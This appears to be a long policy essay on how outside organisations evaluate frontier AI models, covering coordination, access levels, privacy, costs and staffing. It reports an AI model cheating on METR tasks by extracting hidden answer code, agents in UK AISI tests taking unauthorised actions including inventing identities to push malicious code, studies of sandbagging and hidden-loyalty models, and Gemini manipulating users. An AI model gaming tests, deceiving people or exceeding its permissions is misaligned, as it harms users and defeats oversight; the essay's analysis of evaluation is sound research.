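The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard gives evaluators common terms to ask for, so they don't have to negotiate each contract from scratch. In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. They want every frontier developer to embed several evaluation organisations, covering a range of priority risks, and to let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. The signatories also say developers shouldn't own or govern these organisations, have other significant commercial business with them, or reward them for particular findings.

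If developers accepted these conditions, testing would cover more risks. But the letter leaves the choice of evaluators to developers, and they can't learn from a standard which qualified teams are available.

The Forum's rules on independence also have critics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He says the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also objects that the standard can't stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators, who may soften a report to get invited back.

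A coordinator might remove that pressure, which better disclosure won't do. If another body decided who tested the next model, by judging past work or even by random assignment, an evaluator would have less to gain from pleasing the developer. The evaluator might try to please the coordinator instead, which would be an improvement only if the coordinator wanted accurate results.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

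Developers have the largest testing teams, and in the summer of 2025 two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the results in August.

The exchange revealed differences that a company testing only its own models could easily miss, and each company could see from the other's results what its own tests had made it good at. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse. In OpenAI's tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

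All these models were already on sale, so the exchange did not shorten the wait for tests before release. A coordinator might arrange more exchanges in the weeks after a launch, when the developer's testers may have time to spare. Persuading a company to show an unreleased model to a competitor would be harder.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a proposal posted on an online forum, suggests that developers give their private tests to third-party organisations. These organisations would run the tests on many companies' models without revealing the questions or giving companies access to each other's models. None of them would depend on any single funder, and AI companies would have no seats on their boards.

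Other new schemes try to avoid repeated work. The US standards agency, NIST, runs a programme in which developers voluntarily submit models for tests on data that wasn't available during training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Appia, a framework from the Linux Foundation, lets customers reuse a supplier's assessment instead of doing their own, as described in *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*. A hospital buying an AI product could use evidence about the underlying model and concentrate on how the product handles the hospital's records. Neither scheme assigns unreleased models to whichever evaluator is available.

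### What the law requires

Governments have begun to write outside evaluation into their rules, but they have mostly regulated evaluators and left the choice to developers.

| Rule | Who may evaluate | Who vets them | Who assigns the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified, independent external evaluators | The developer, using the code's criteria | The developer |
| EU AI Act, when the Commission investigates | The AI Office or independent experts | The European Commission | The European Commission |
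| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent verification organisations and registered evaluators | State law provides standards and a registry | Developers contract with evaluators |
| White House accord | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | No approving body | The developer |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code specifies when independent assessments are required, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. For the most capable models, the developer must have outsiders test for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators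 of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the Commission's AI Office held on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence.

This duty has two exceptions. A developer needn't bring in outsiders if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already shown to be safe. The developer is also excused if it starts looking early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

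A coordinator could help apply the exception for failed searches by keeping a list of vetted evaluators and telling the developer, or the AI Office, when a suitable team was available. Public calls for evaluators would also provide some of the missing evidence on idle capacity. If 15 qualified groups answered a call for one biology test, capacity would look plentiful. If none did, that would suggest that skilled evaluators are scarce or that the terms are poor.

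The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, either to investigate systemic risks or when a developer's information isn't enough to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission would use this power for investigations, and most models could reach the market without an evaluator assigned by the Commission.

California enacted two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit, with recommendations due in November. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both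 laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine, which can create a conflict of interest.

A registry would help a coordinator find evaluators, and standards would help it vet them. But to put an idle team to use, California would also need to know the team's skills, when it was free and whether a developer would accept it.

The White House accord, a pledge six companies signed in September 2026, is the least demanding. NPR reports that the accord signalled the government would not regulate AI for now, and that evaluators have no uniform rules to follow. A developer could keep the pledge by using one evaluator it chose itself, even if 20 others were idle.

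### Delay at the coordinator

A coordinator could become the new bottleneck. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. If a coordinator had taken three of them to choose an evaluator, one day would have been left for testing. Vetting could take even longer, since a small office that could check two organisations a month would need ten months to clear 20.

Much of this work can happen before a model arrives. The coordinator could clear evaluators during quiet months and assign teams from a developer's forecast, as UK AISI designs its experiments in advance. It could start with organisations whose security a developer has already checked. It could also assign only a minimum set of tests and leave developers free to commission others, so that a delay by the coordinator wouldn't stop all testing.

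A public coordinator can also be unstable. According to Axios, CAISI changed significantly at the start of President Trump's term, and one of its directors was reportedly pushed out after four days. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that government institutes could lose funding and become a single point of failure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that international organisations can become "zombies", which survive on paper after their best staff leave or member states turn them into political tools. Having several coordinators, perhaps one for each type of risk, would limit the damage if one failed, but they would need to coordinate with each other.

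### Whom accreditation would favour

A coordinator that accredits evaluators could entrench the organisations already in the field. If accreditation required experience with unreleased models, METR and Apollo Research would qualify easily, while a university group would need accreditation to get that experience. The 2023 proposal would make this worse by limiting the number of certificates for each risk. The limit was meant to make evaluators compete by doing better work, but the current holders would have an advantage at every renewal.

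Thurnherr and colleagues prefer accreditation that endorses good evaluators without excluding everyone else, and they want a clear, public path to it. For instance, a university group could test a model already on sale, have an established evaluator compare the results with its own, and then be accredited for that kind of test. This would add work for the busiest evaluators, at least at first.

The rules could also favour developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people and overlook the harms that affect people most. A company might point to an accredited evaluator's approval after an accident, even if the test had covered a different risk. The coordinator could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the risks nobody had tested, which developers and evaluators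 have less reason to publish themselves.

### Why developers and states might not cooperate

A coordinator can't give testers access to a model if its developer refuses. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind argued that developers were best placed to evaluate what their models can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rejected that argument because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities that are at least as sensitive. But IAEA inspectors rely on treaties and agreements between states. If developers had no legal duty to give access, an AI coordinator would depend on those that found its help useful, and the developers that most needed testing might stay away.

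Governments would have their own reasons to hold back. A test that shows how a model can attack a power grid may reveal a weapon as well as a danger. UK AISI reports that participants at a meeting of government institutes saw a tension between being open about methods and helping others reproduce dangerous abilities. They did not settle what evaluators should share. Even so, political interest is growing. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

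A coordinator could prevent duplication with only a record of which model a team had tested, for which risk, with what level of access and on what date. A government might agree to share this record while keeping the methods and findings secret. But a coordinator that didn't know the findings couldn't tell which risks needed a second test, and it couldn't warn other developers about a shared weakness.

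Some governments will share neither results nor access. Scale AI expects that Chinese developers won't voluntarily give the United States early access to their models, so American evaluators would have to wait for release. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a weakness that ordinary product certification doesn't have. A country can keep uncertified food out of its shops whatever its neighbours do, but a dangerous AI system in one country can harm people in another. National coordinators could still organise tests of models developed in their own countries, and governments that trust each other could also run joint tests.

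## Which tests can be done without deep access

A coordinating body could assign outside organisations only the tests that developers give them enough access to run. Many organisations could share the work if most useful tests need little more than the ability to send a model questions, but extra evaluators would have much less to do if most require access to the model's internal workings or the company's records.

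### Three levels of access

In January 2026, before the proposal for embedded assessments, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed a scale for describing what evaluators get. The scale separates access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Access to a model can be divided into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and can train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning). With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all the model's internal calculations.

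Combining depth with information and time gives three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning, and safety filters on or off | Standing instructions, tools, broad topics in the training data, the developer's statements about its own results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Find obvious weaknesses |
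| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the developer's test methods and more of the model's settings | At least 20 business days | Draw out hidden abilities, measure more precisely, aim attacks at weak safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations and filters | Adds the contents of datasets and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Search inside the model for dangerous abilities, check the developer's results |

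Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 now.

Many evaluators don't get even AL1 access. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra for only four of the 20 days. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which will study the internal workings of models, may change that.

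The access levels describe how far an evaluator can see into a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the access is. A helpful-only version belongs to AL1, but it would help a criminal far more than the next-word probabilities in AL2. A test that needs only black-box access may therefore still be unsuitable for most organisations. University groups that test released models through a public API work below AL1.

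Grey-box access can also save time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. An evaluator who can only read its answers might ask 100 times and get an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points. One who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer can read the 60% after a single request. That would help testers who have only a few days or who share a rate-limited endpoint.

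### What a limited test can miss

This kind of testing always risks a false negative, which means missing a dangerous ability the model has. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator asked badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes the abilities a model demonstrates as a lower bound on what it can do. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the bad behaviour found in testing is also a lower bound, because nobody can try every possible input.

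Suppose a model gives dangerous help only when a request contains an unusual combination of details, and one test prompt in 100,000 contains it. An evaluator who sends 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if the number of tests multiplied by the chance that each one triggers the problem is small, an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can't reduce the error in the risk estimate below a certain level. This holds even if the evaluator adapts each question to the previous answers.

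The paper proposes examining the model's internals to solve this. But its argument also partly supports open testing, because the problem arises when real users ask things that the test hardly covers. If a more varied group of testers made the trigger ten times as likely to come up, the same 10,000 prompts would have a 63% chance of exposing it.

False negatives also come from unskilled testing. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, how testers set up a model mattered much more than moving to a newer version. A university group that questions a model without giving it tools might find it harmless when a specialist with the same access and better scaffolding would find it dangerous, and giving the university group AL3 would not fix this.

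Even the most skilled tester can't answer some questions from a model's outputs. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without guardrails. METR (2026) found that Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

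METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It was more worried about a future model that seemed well behaved, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment test can't rule this out and that doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out another limitation of black-box tests. They may find an input that defeats a safeguard without revealing which part of the model was responsible. This matters less for sharing the work, because the developer can investigate the cause once it has the report. An outsider needs to know the cause mainly to judge whether the developer's repair will last.

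### Why developers limit access

Developers worry first about theft of the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who stole the weights would get the trained model without paying for it. Evaluators can do some grey-box and white-box tests through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but an evaluator who sees enough of the model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of it.

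Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways, such as through next-word probabilities, which can reveal the size of a model's internal layers. Developers also guard their training methods, because better methods let a competitor reach the same performance with less computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that such advances halve the computing power needed about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor 16 months behind could cut its computing needs by three-quarters if it learned all the newer methods at once.

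The third worry is misuse. A malicious evaluator, or anyone who obtained an evaluator's login, could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. The contractor was not an evaluator, but each outside organisation with access adds people whose accounts can be misused in the same way.

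A trustworthy evaluator can cause harm by accident. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI tested models' hacking abilities with internet access and with the developers' safety filters off, to measure their full ability. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. To get malicious code into somebody's genuine open-source software, one agent invented identities and used them to try to persuade the maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, UK AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts.

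If one of the most experienced evaluators needed better containment, a university group would probably need a lot of help to run the same test. OpenAI's precautions for Astra give an idea of the standard. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its checkpoints and monitored everything the model did in internal use, including its reasoning.

Soon after the UK tests, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report that Ticong cites. The reason is not public. At the time, only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which had the same restriction.

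Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these dangers with expiring accounts, records of what evaluators do, confidentiality agreements and on-site work. The security argument against giving access is still strong for helpful-only models and internal systems, but weak for next-word probabilities, which a developer could offer to many vetted groups under contract.

### What evaluators need to hide

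Evaluators also have information to protect, mainly their test questions. These lose much of their value once they enter the developer's training data, and questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars recognised official tests from steering position, speed and other signs, and changed how the emissions controls worked during them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this would have been much harder if Volkswagen had known less about the test procedure. An AI developer could adjust its system for a test more easily, because it runs the server and usually knows when a test is taking place.

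They call the two-sided conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party. If M is the model's owner and E the evaluator, the problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator may need the training data to find out whether a model has memorised the answers, and the developer wants to hide that data. The developer may have promised legal protection to testers who follow its rules, and so wants to watch what they do, but watching reveals the questions. Several arrangements could reduce the conflict, though Bucknall and colleagues find that most of them mainly protect the developer:

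| Arrangement | Protection for the developer | Protection for the evaluator | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through the developer's API | Weights stay on its servers | A promise not to keep the questions, which the evaluator can't verify | Usually little more access than a customer gets |
| Evaluator's code runs on the developer's system | Developer approves all code first | None, since the developer reads the test | Developer must review each test |
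| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a result without revealing the data behind it | Weights stay secret | None in the designs so far, which show the developer the whole test | Too slow for very large computations |
| Secure enclave, a sealed area on a chip | Weights stay secret, but a trial revealed the model's architecture | Questions can stay secret | The trial covered only benchmarks, and all parties must be online together |
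| Neutral intermediary that sees both sides | Intermediary passes on only what the evaluator needs | Intermediary keeps the questions | Both must trust it, and the developer gives up some control |

A coordinating body could act as the intermediary without waiting for new technology. One smaller, easier step would be for developers to give every version of a model a unique code, so that evaluators could check that the public got the version they tested. The code need not reveal anything about how the model works, but evaluators would need some way to verify the code.

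Keeping test methods secret from the developer can also make a test less effective. After METR's early test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that independence may be worth some repeated work.

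Sharing tests among many organisations makes the questions harder to keep secret. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking a set of questions, 20 organisations using the same set would have a 33% chance of at least one leak. Giving each organisation its own questions would limit the damage, but somebody would then have to check that the sets were equally hard.

### Which tests many organisations could share

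The table applies these considerations to eight kinds of test. A dagger (†) marks an entry that is a judgement. The other entries are based on what evaluators and developers have done or reported.

| Test | Access needed | Can it wait until release? | Could many organisations do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language coverage | Public API† | Yes, for most faults† | Yes† |
| Professional advice, such as law or medicine | Public API† | Yes, for most faults† | Yes, with qualified people† |
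| Attacks on safeguards | Public API for common attacks, filter scores and design details for subtle ones | Partly† | Yes for common attacks, few for subtle ones |
| Cyber ability without safeguards | AL1, with filters off | No† | Few, because of containment† |
| Biological risk | AL1, with a helpful-only version | No† | Many could write questions, few could run them† |
| Hidden aims or abilities | Disputed, from AL1 to AL3 | No† | Many on open models, few on unreleased ones† |
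| Review of training data | Datasets and records, as in AL3 | Partly† | Few† |
| Monitoring of internal use | The company's systems, records and staff, mostly beyond AL3 | No | Few |

Attacks on safeguards are the best example of a test that can be split between the public and specialist teams. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find complex weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to uncover. Anthropic gave the two government teams unprotected models, details of its safeguards and its filters' scores for their attacks. One attack they developed led the company to restructure its safeguards. UK AISI also says it needed in-depth access for this work. Neither account compares the results with those of an equally skilled team that had less access.

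Outside testers can hardly begin to review training data using only public documents. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that the data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, and that it filtered out some harmful material. A biologist can't tell from this whether the model was trained on a particular set of dangerous papers. A review after release could still uncover privacy or copyright problems, but it would come too late to keep a dangerous paper out of the model's training data.

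Some tests that must start before release could continue afterwards with more people. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code already expects developers to give outside evaluators access to the least restricted versions of a model, and to its reasoning, for monitoring after release. Vetted university groups could use this access to repeat and extend the first tests without competing for the same few days before release.

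Much of the work can be shared if it is measured by the number of tests. A hundred languages and 20 professions make 2,000 combinations, and hardly any of those tests would need secret access. But METR and SecureBio don't spend their time on such combinations, so giving these tests to universities would widen coverage without shortening the queue for the specialists. To shorten it, other organisations would have to take over parts of the cyber, biology and safeguard tests, such as writing questions, checking answers and trying common attacks.

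### Comparing levels of access on the same models

The best way to settle how much the level of access matters would be to run the same test on the same model at several levels of access, with equally skilled teams and equal time, and compare what the teams missed at each level. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a closed frontier model. Two studies of smaller, open models come close, but their results support different conclusions.

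*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. A second team had to identify those two. In the first phase it could question the models and examine their internals, and it classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, correcting two earlier mistakes but making a new one. Both scores were worse than guessing.

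When the researchers later trained the models on all the tasks, both deceptive models showed their full abilities. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made them look deceptive. The second team had run out of time to train every model on every task, so more time might have helped as much as more access. The order of access in the study also doesn't match the AL scale, because the team could see the models' internals (AL3) before it could train them (AL2). With five models and one team, a difference of one correct answer could easily be chance.

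For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

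White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents about it and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. One white-box method, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22%.

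Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a skilled person might do better with the same white-box tools. The best black-box tools needed control over how the model received its text, for instance to make it continue a document instead of answering a question, and a public API may not allow that. The results give good reason to doubt that deeper access always helps testers find more, but they don't show that ordinary customers could do the same work.

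A developer could run the missing comparison on a retired model, whose trade secrets matter less. It could plant 20 faults in the model and randomly assign several teams to each access level. With only one team per level, differences in skill could hide the effect of access. If the AL1 teams found 17 faults and the AL3 teams found 18, there would be little reason to reserve this kind of test for evaluators with deep access. If the AL1 teams found only eight, giving the test to more organisations at AL1 would mostly produce more false negatives.

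## Whether money, computing power or skilled people limit testing

An outside organisation can run only the tests its access allows, and it also needs computing power, staff and good test materials. New organisations would add useful testing only if they brought whatever is in shortest supply. METR seems to be shortest of staff, while many smaller groups still lack money.

### What a test costs to run

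An evaluator usually pays for all the text a model reads and writes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports costs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. The leaderboard's team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, in which agents built on nine models attempted the tasks in nine benchmarks. That is an average of $1.84 per attempt at a task, or $494 to put one model through one benchmark. Another researcher spent $46,000 reproducing the work, which makes the total credible.

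Costs vary widely around these averages. Running all of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants, once cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and its set-up. The upper figure was calculated without the discount that developers give for text a model has already processed.

The $40,000 also paid for only one attempt at each task, and an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In one test of customer-service agents, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed all eight times. If the agent had a 60% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have passed only 1.7% of tasks all eight times, so it was probably dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Testers can't tell which tasks are which from one attempt at each. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would take about 174,000 runs and cost $320,000.

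Newer tests can cost far more per attempt. In one METR test, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR allowed up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, which would pay for about 5,400 average attempts on the leaderboard.

Evaluators can shorten a set of fixed questions with little loss of accuracy because a small share of the questions usually accounts for most of the difference between models. Researchers cut one well-known set from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Others reduced the computing needed for a large collection of tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models.

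Agent tests can't be shortened as much as fixed-question tests. Each task may involve many steps, and the outcome can change from one attempt to the next, so a handful of tasks gives a noisy ranking. Each remaining task also needs a full, expensive attempt. The best shortcut that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that agents have passed 30 to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. At best, a $10,000 agent test might therefore fall to about $2,900, whereas a fixed-question test at the same price might fall to $50 or $100. No general shortcut exists for tests in which the agent has to train a model.

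Even the large savings are of limited use to safety testers. The shortened test sets preserve the ranking of models, but a tester looking for a rare dangerous answer still has to send a great many requests.

Skill can replace some of the spending, and a group new to this work could easily spend more and learn less from its tests. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A separate $22,000 project found that some agent set-ups cost 33 times as much as others on the same tasks.

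Computing costs therefore limit some organisations more than others. The $320,000 for eight repeats would be less than half of one per cent of what METR raised in six months of 2026, and developers also give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. A new organisation without such an arrangement has to pay. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, because many groups couldn't afford the full test at about $9,500 per agent. A new group that spends its budget on a test others have already run will mostly confirm a known result.

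### Money and staff at METR and Vals AI

METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That is roughly ten times the 2024 rate, although donors may pay the commitments over several years. Earlier in 2026, the Indian Express profile *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit. METR had about 35 employees in the summer and still fewer than 50 full-time staff in October.

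Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider that the problem was talent. Business Standard, which relayed the interview, reported that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At the top salary, $71 million would pay 35 people for four years.

金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Business Insider report, adds that Barnes wanted METR to be many times larger and said it could raise the money. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage of people already limited how many questions METR could study, especially about models' internal reasoning, and that he would be happy to see ten times as many people in the field. Chris Painter, METR's president, said it paid close to what AI companies do but did not offer shares. He thought more of those companies' employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could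 then grow very quickly.

METR's job page fits this account. It promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but base salary excludes shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company.

In May, Barnes had described a broader shortage, writing that METR and other independent groups felt "woefully under-resourced" (statement quoted in full in Haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). She said they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments requested. Donors have since eased the shortage of money. If staff numbers still stay almost flat, that will support her later diagnosis. It is too early to be sure, because much of the money arrived during the same months and recruiting specialists takes time.

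Vals AI, a for-profit company, has grown more easily, going from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announcing a $40 million funding round in August. But its benchmarks of professional work require different skills from searching a developer's internal systems for flaws, and as a startup it can presumably offer recruits shares. Its growth shows that an evaluator can hire quickly, but not that METR could fill its posts by trying harder.

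Some smaller nonprofits receive grants of a few hundred thousand dollars for this work. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to a team at FAR.AI, slightly less than METR's highest advertised salary. The grant pays for tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needs these tests to enforce the AI Act but lacks the capacity to run them itself. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for a six-month task force on manipulation.

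Founders Pledge has an interest in presenting its grants as successful, but the Gemini case is a concrete result from a fairly small organisation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because nobody has settled who will support evaluators. He and Barnes can both be right, since another $500,000 might only leave METR with more unfilled jobs but could pay for most of a year's work at another organisation.

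### Whether new organisations would add people

Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If new organisations recruit from existing ones, the number of evaluators stays the same and overheads rise. For example, if 300 people work at 30 organisations and each organisation needs two people for contracts and security, 240 are left to run tests. If the same 300 people worked at 45 organisations, 210 would be left, one-eighth fewer.

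Recruiting from developers would add outside evaluators, but it could weaken the developers' own safety work. Barnes said the companies' safety and security teams were among those that felt under-resourced. Such moves may still be worthwhile, since outsiders can publish things that employees can't, but they don't increase the total number of people working on safety.

Organisations add the most when they bring in specialists who don't yet evaluate AI, such as virologists, lawyers or hospital pharmacists. These people already have jobs, know things that AI researchers don't, and may be willing to give a few weeks a year. They usually lack the engineering skill to run a long agent test.

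Ready-made tools could fill part of that gap. In 2024 a group of donors called The Audacious Project committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND. RAND (2024) said the two would share their methods and tools with other researchers, "significantly lowering the barrier to entry for newer organizations". Government testers later used METR's tasks, but there seems to be no count of new organisations that the project helped to start. Funding shared tools could help a university group more than giving it a grant to try to outbid METR for an engineer.

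### Hard questions and unpublished flaws

A test is most informative when models fail some of it. If two models solve the easiest 90 of 100 problems, only the last ten can show which is better. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

Evaluators need people who can write questions that the best models can't answer, and fewer people can do this as models improve. If a model fails one in ten of the questions that experts draft, they must write 1,000 to get 100 useful ones. If it fails only one in 50, they must write 5,000, and people who can still write such questions can charge more. Companies also have a reason to spend too little on this work, because whoever writes the questions pays for them, while everybody who uses the scores benefits.

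METR did not have enough hard tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. In February 2026 the model solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection. METR estimated that it could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but METR would also have to time people doing them. If three programmers each spent 40 hours on a task at $150 an hour, timing it would cost $18,000, and timing 50 such tasks would cost $900,000. METR can afford that, but may find it harder to recruit enough skilled programmers for the 6,000 hours of work.

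New tasks also take time to build. METR's job advertisement *Member of technical staff, evaluation execution* describes its current collection of tasks as close to saturation, and METR expects to run the replacement on models over the next 6 to 18 months. METR found that the length of task AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months over a six-year period. At that pace, models would handle tasks nearly six times as long after 18 months, so some of the new tasks could be too easy soon after they are introduced. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

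The information needed for hacking tests is unusually expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. He said that doing this responsibly would require his team to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on the market for hacking tools. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

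At those prices, a test with 20 zero-days would cost between $1 million and $2 million, and it might not stay useful for long. A responsible evaluator would want to tell the software's maker about each flaw, and once the maker publishes a fix, the answer can end up in the next model's training data. Several evaluators buying zero-days at once could also push up the price. An organisation whose own staff can find flaws would add a skill that money alone can't easily buy.

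One developer dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save the purchase price, but a capable hacking system would be searching real software that other people depend on. After the unauthorised attacks during tests in 2026, few evaluators would want to be responsible for such a search.

### AI agents as evaluators

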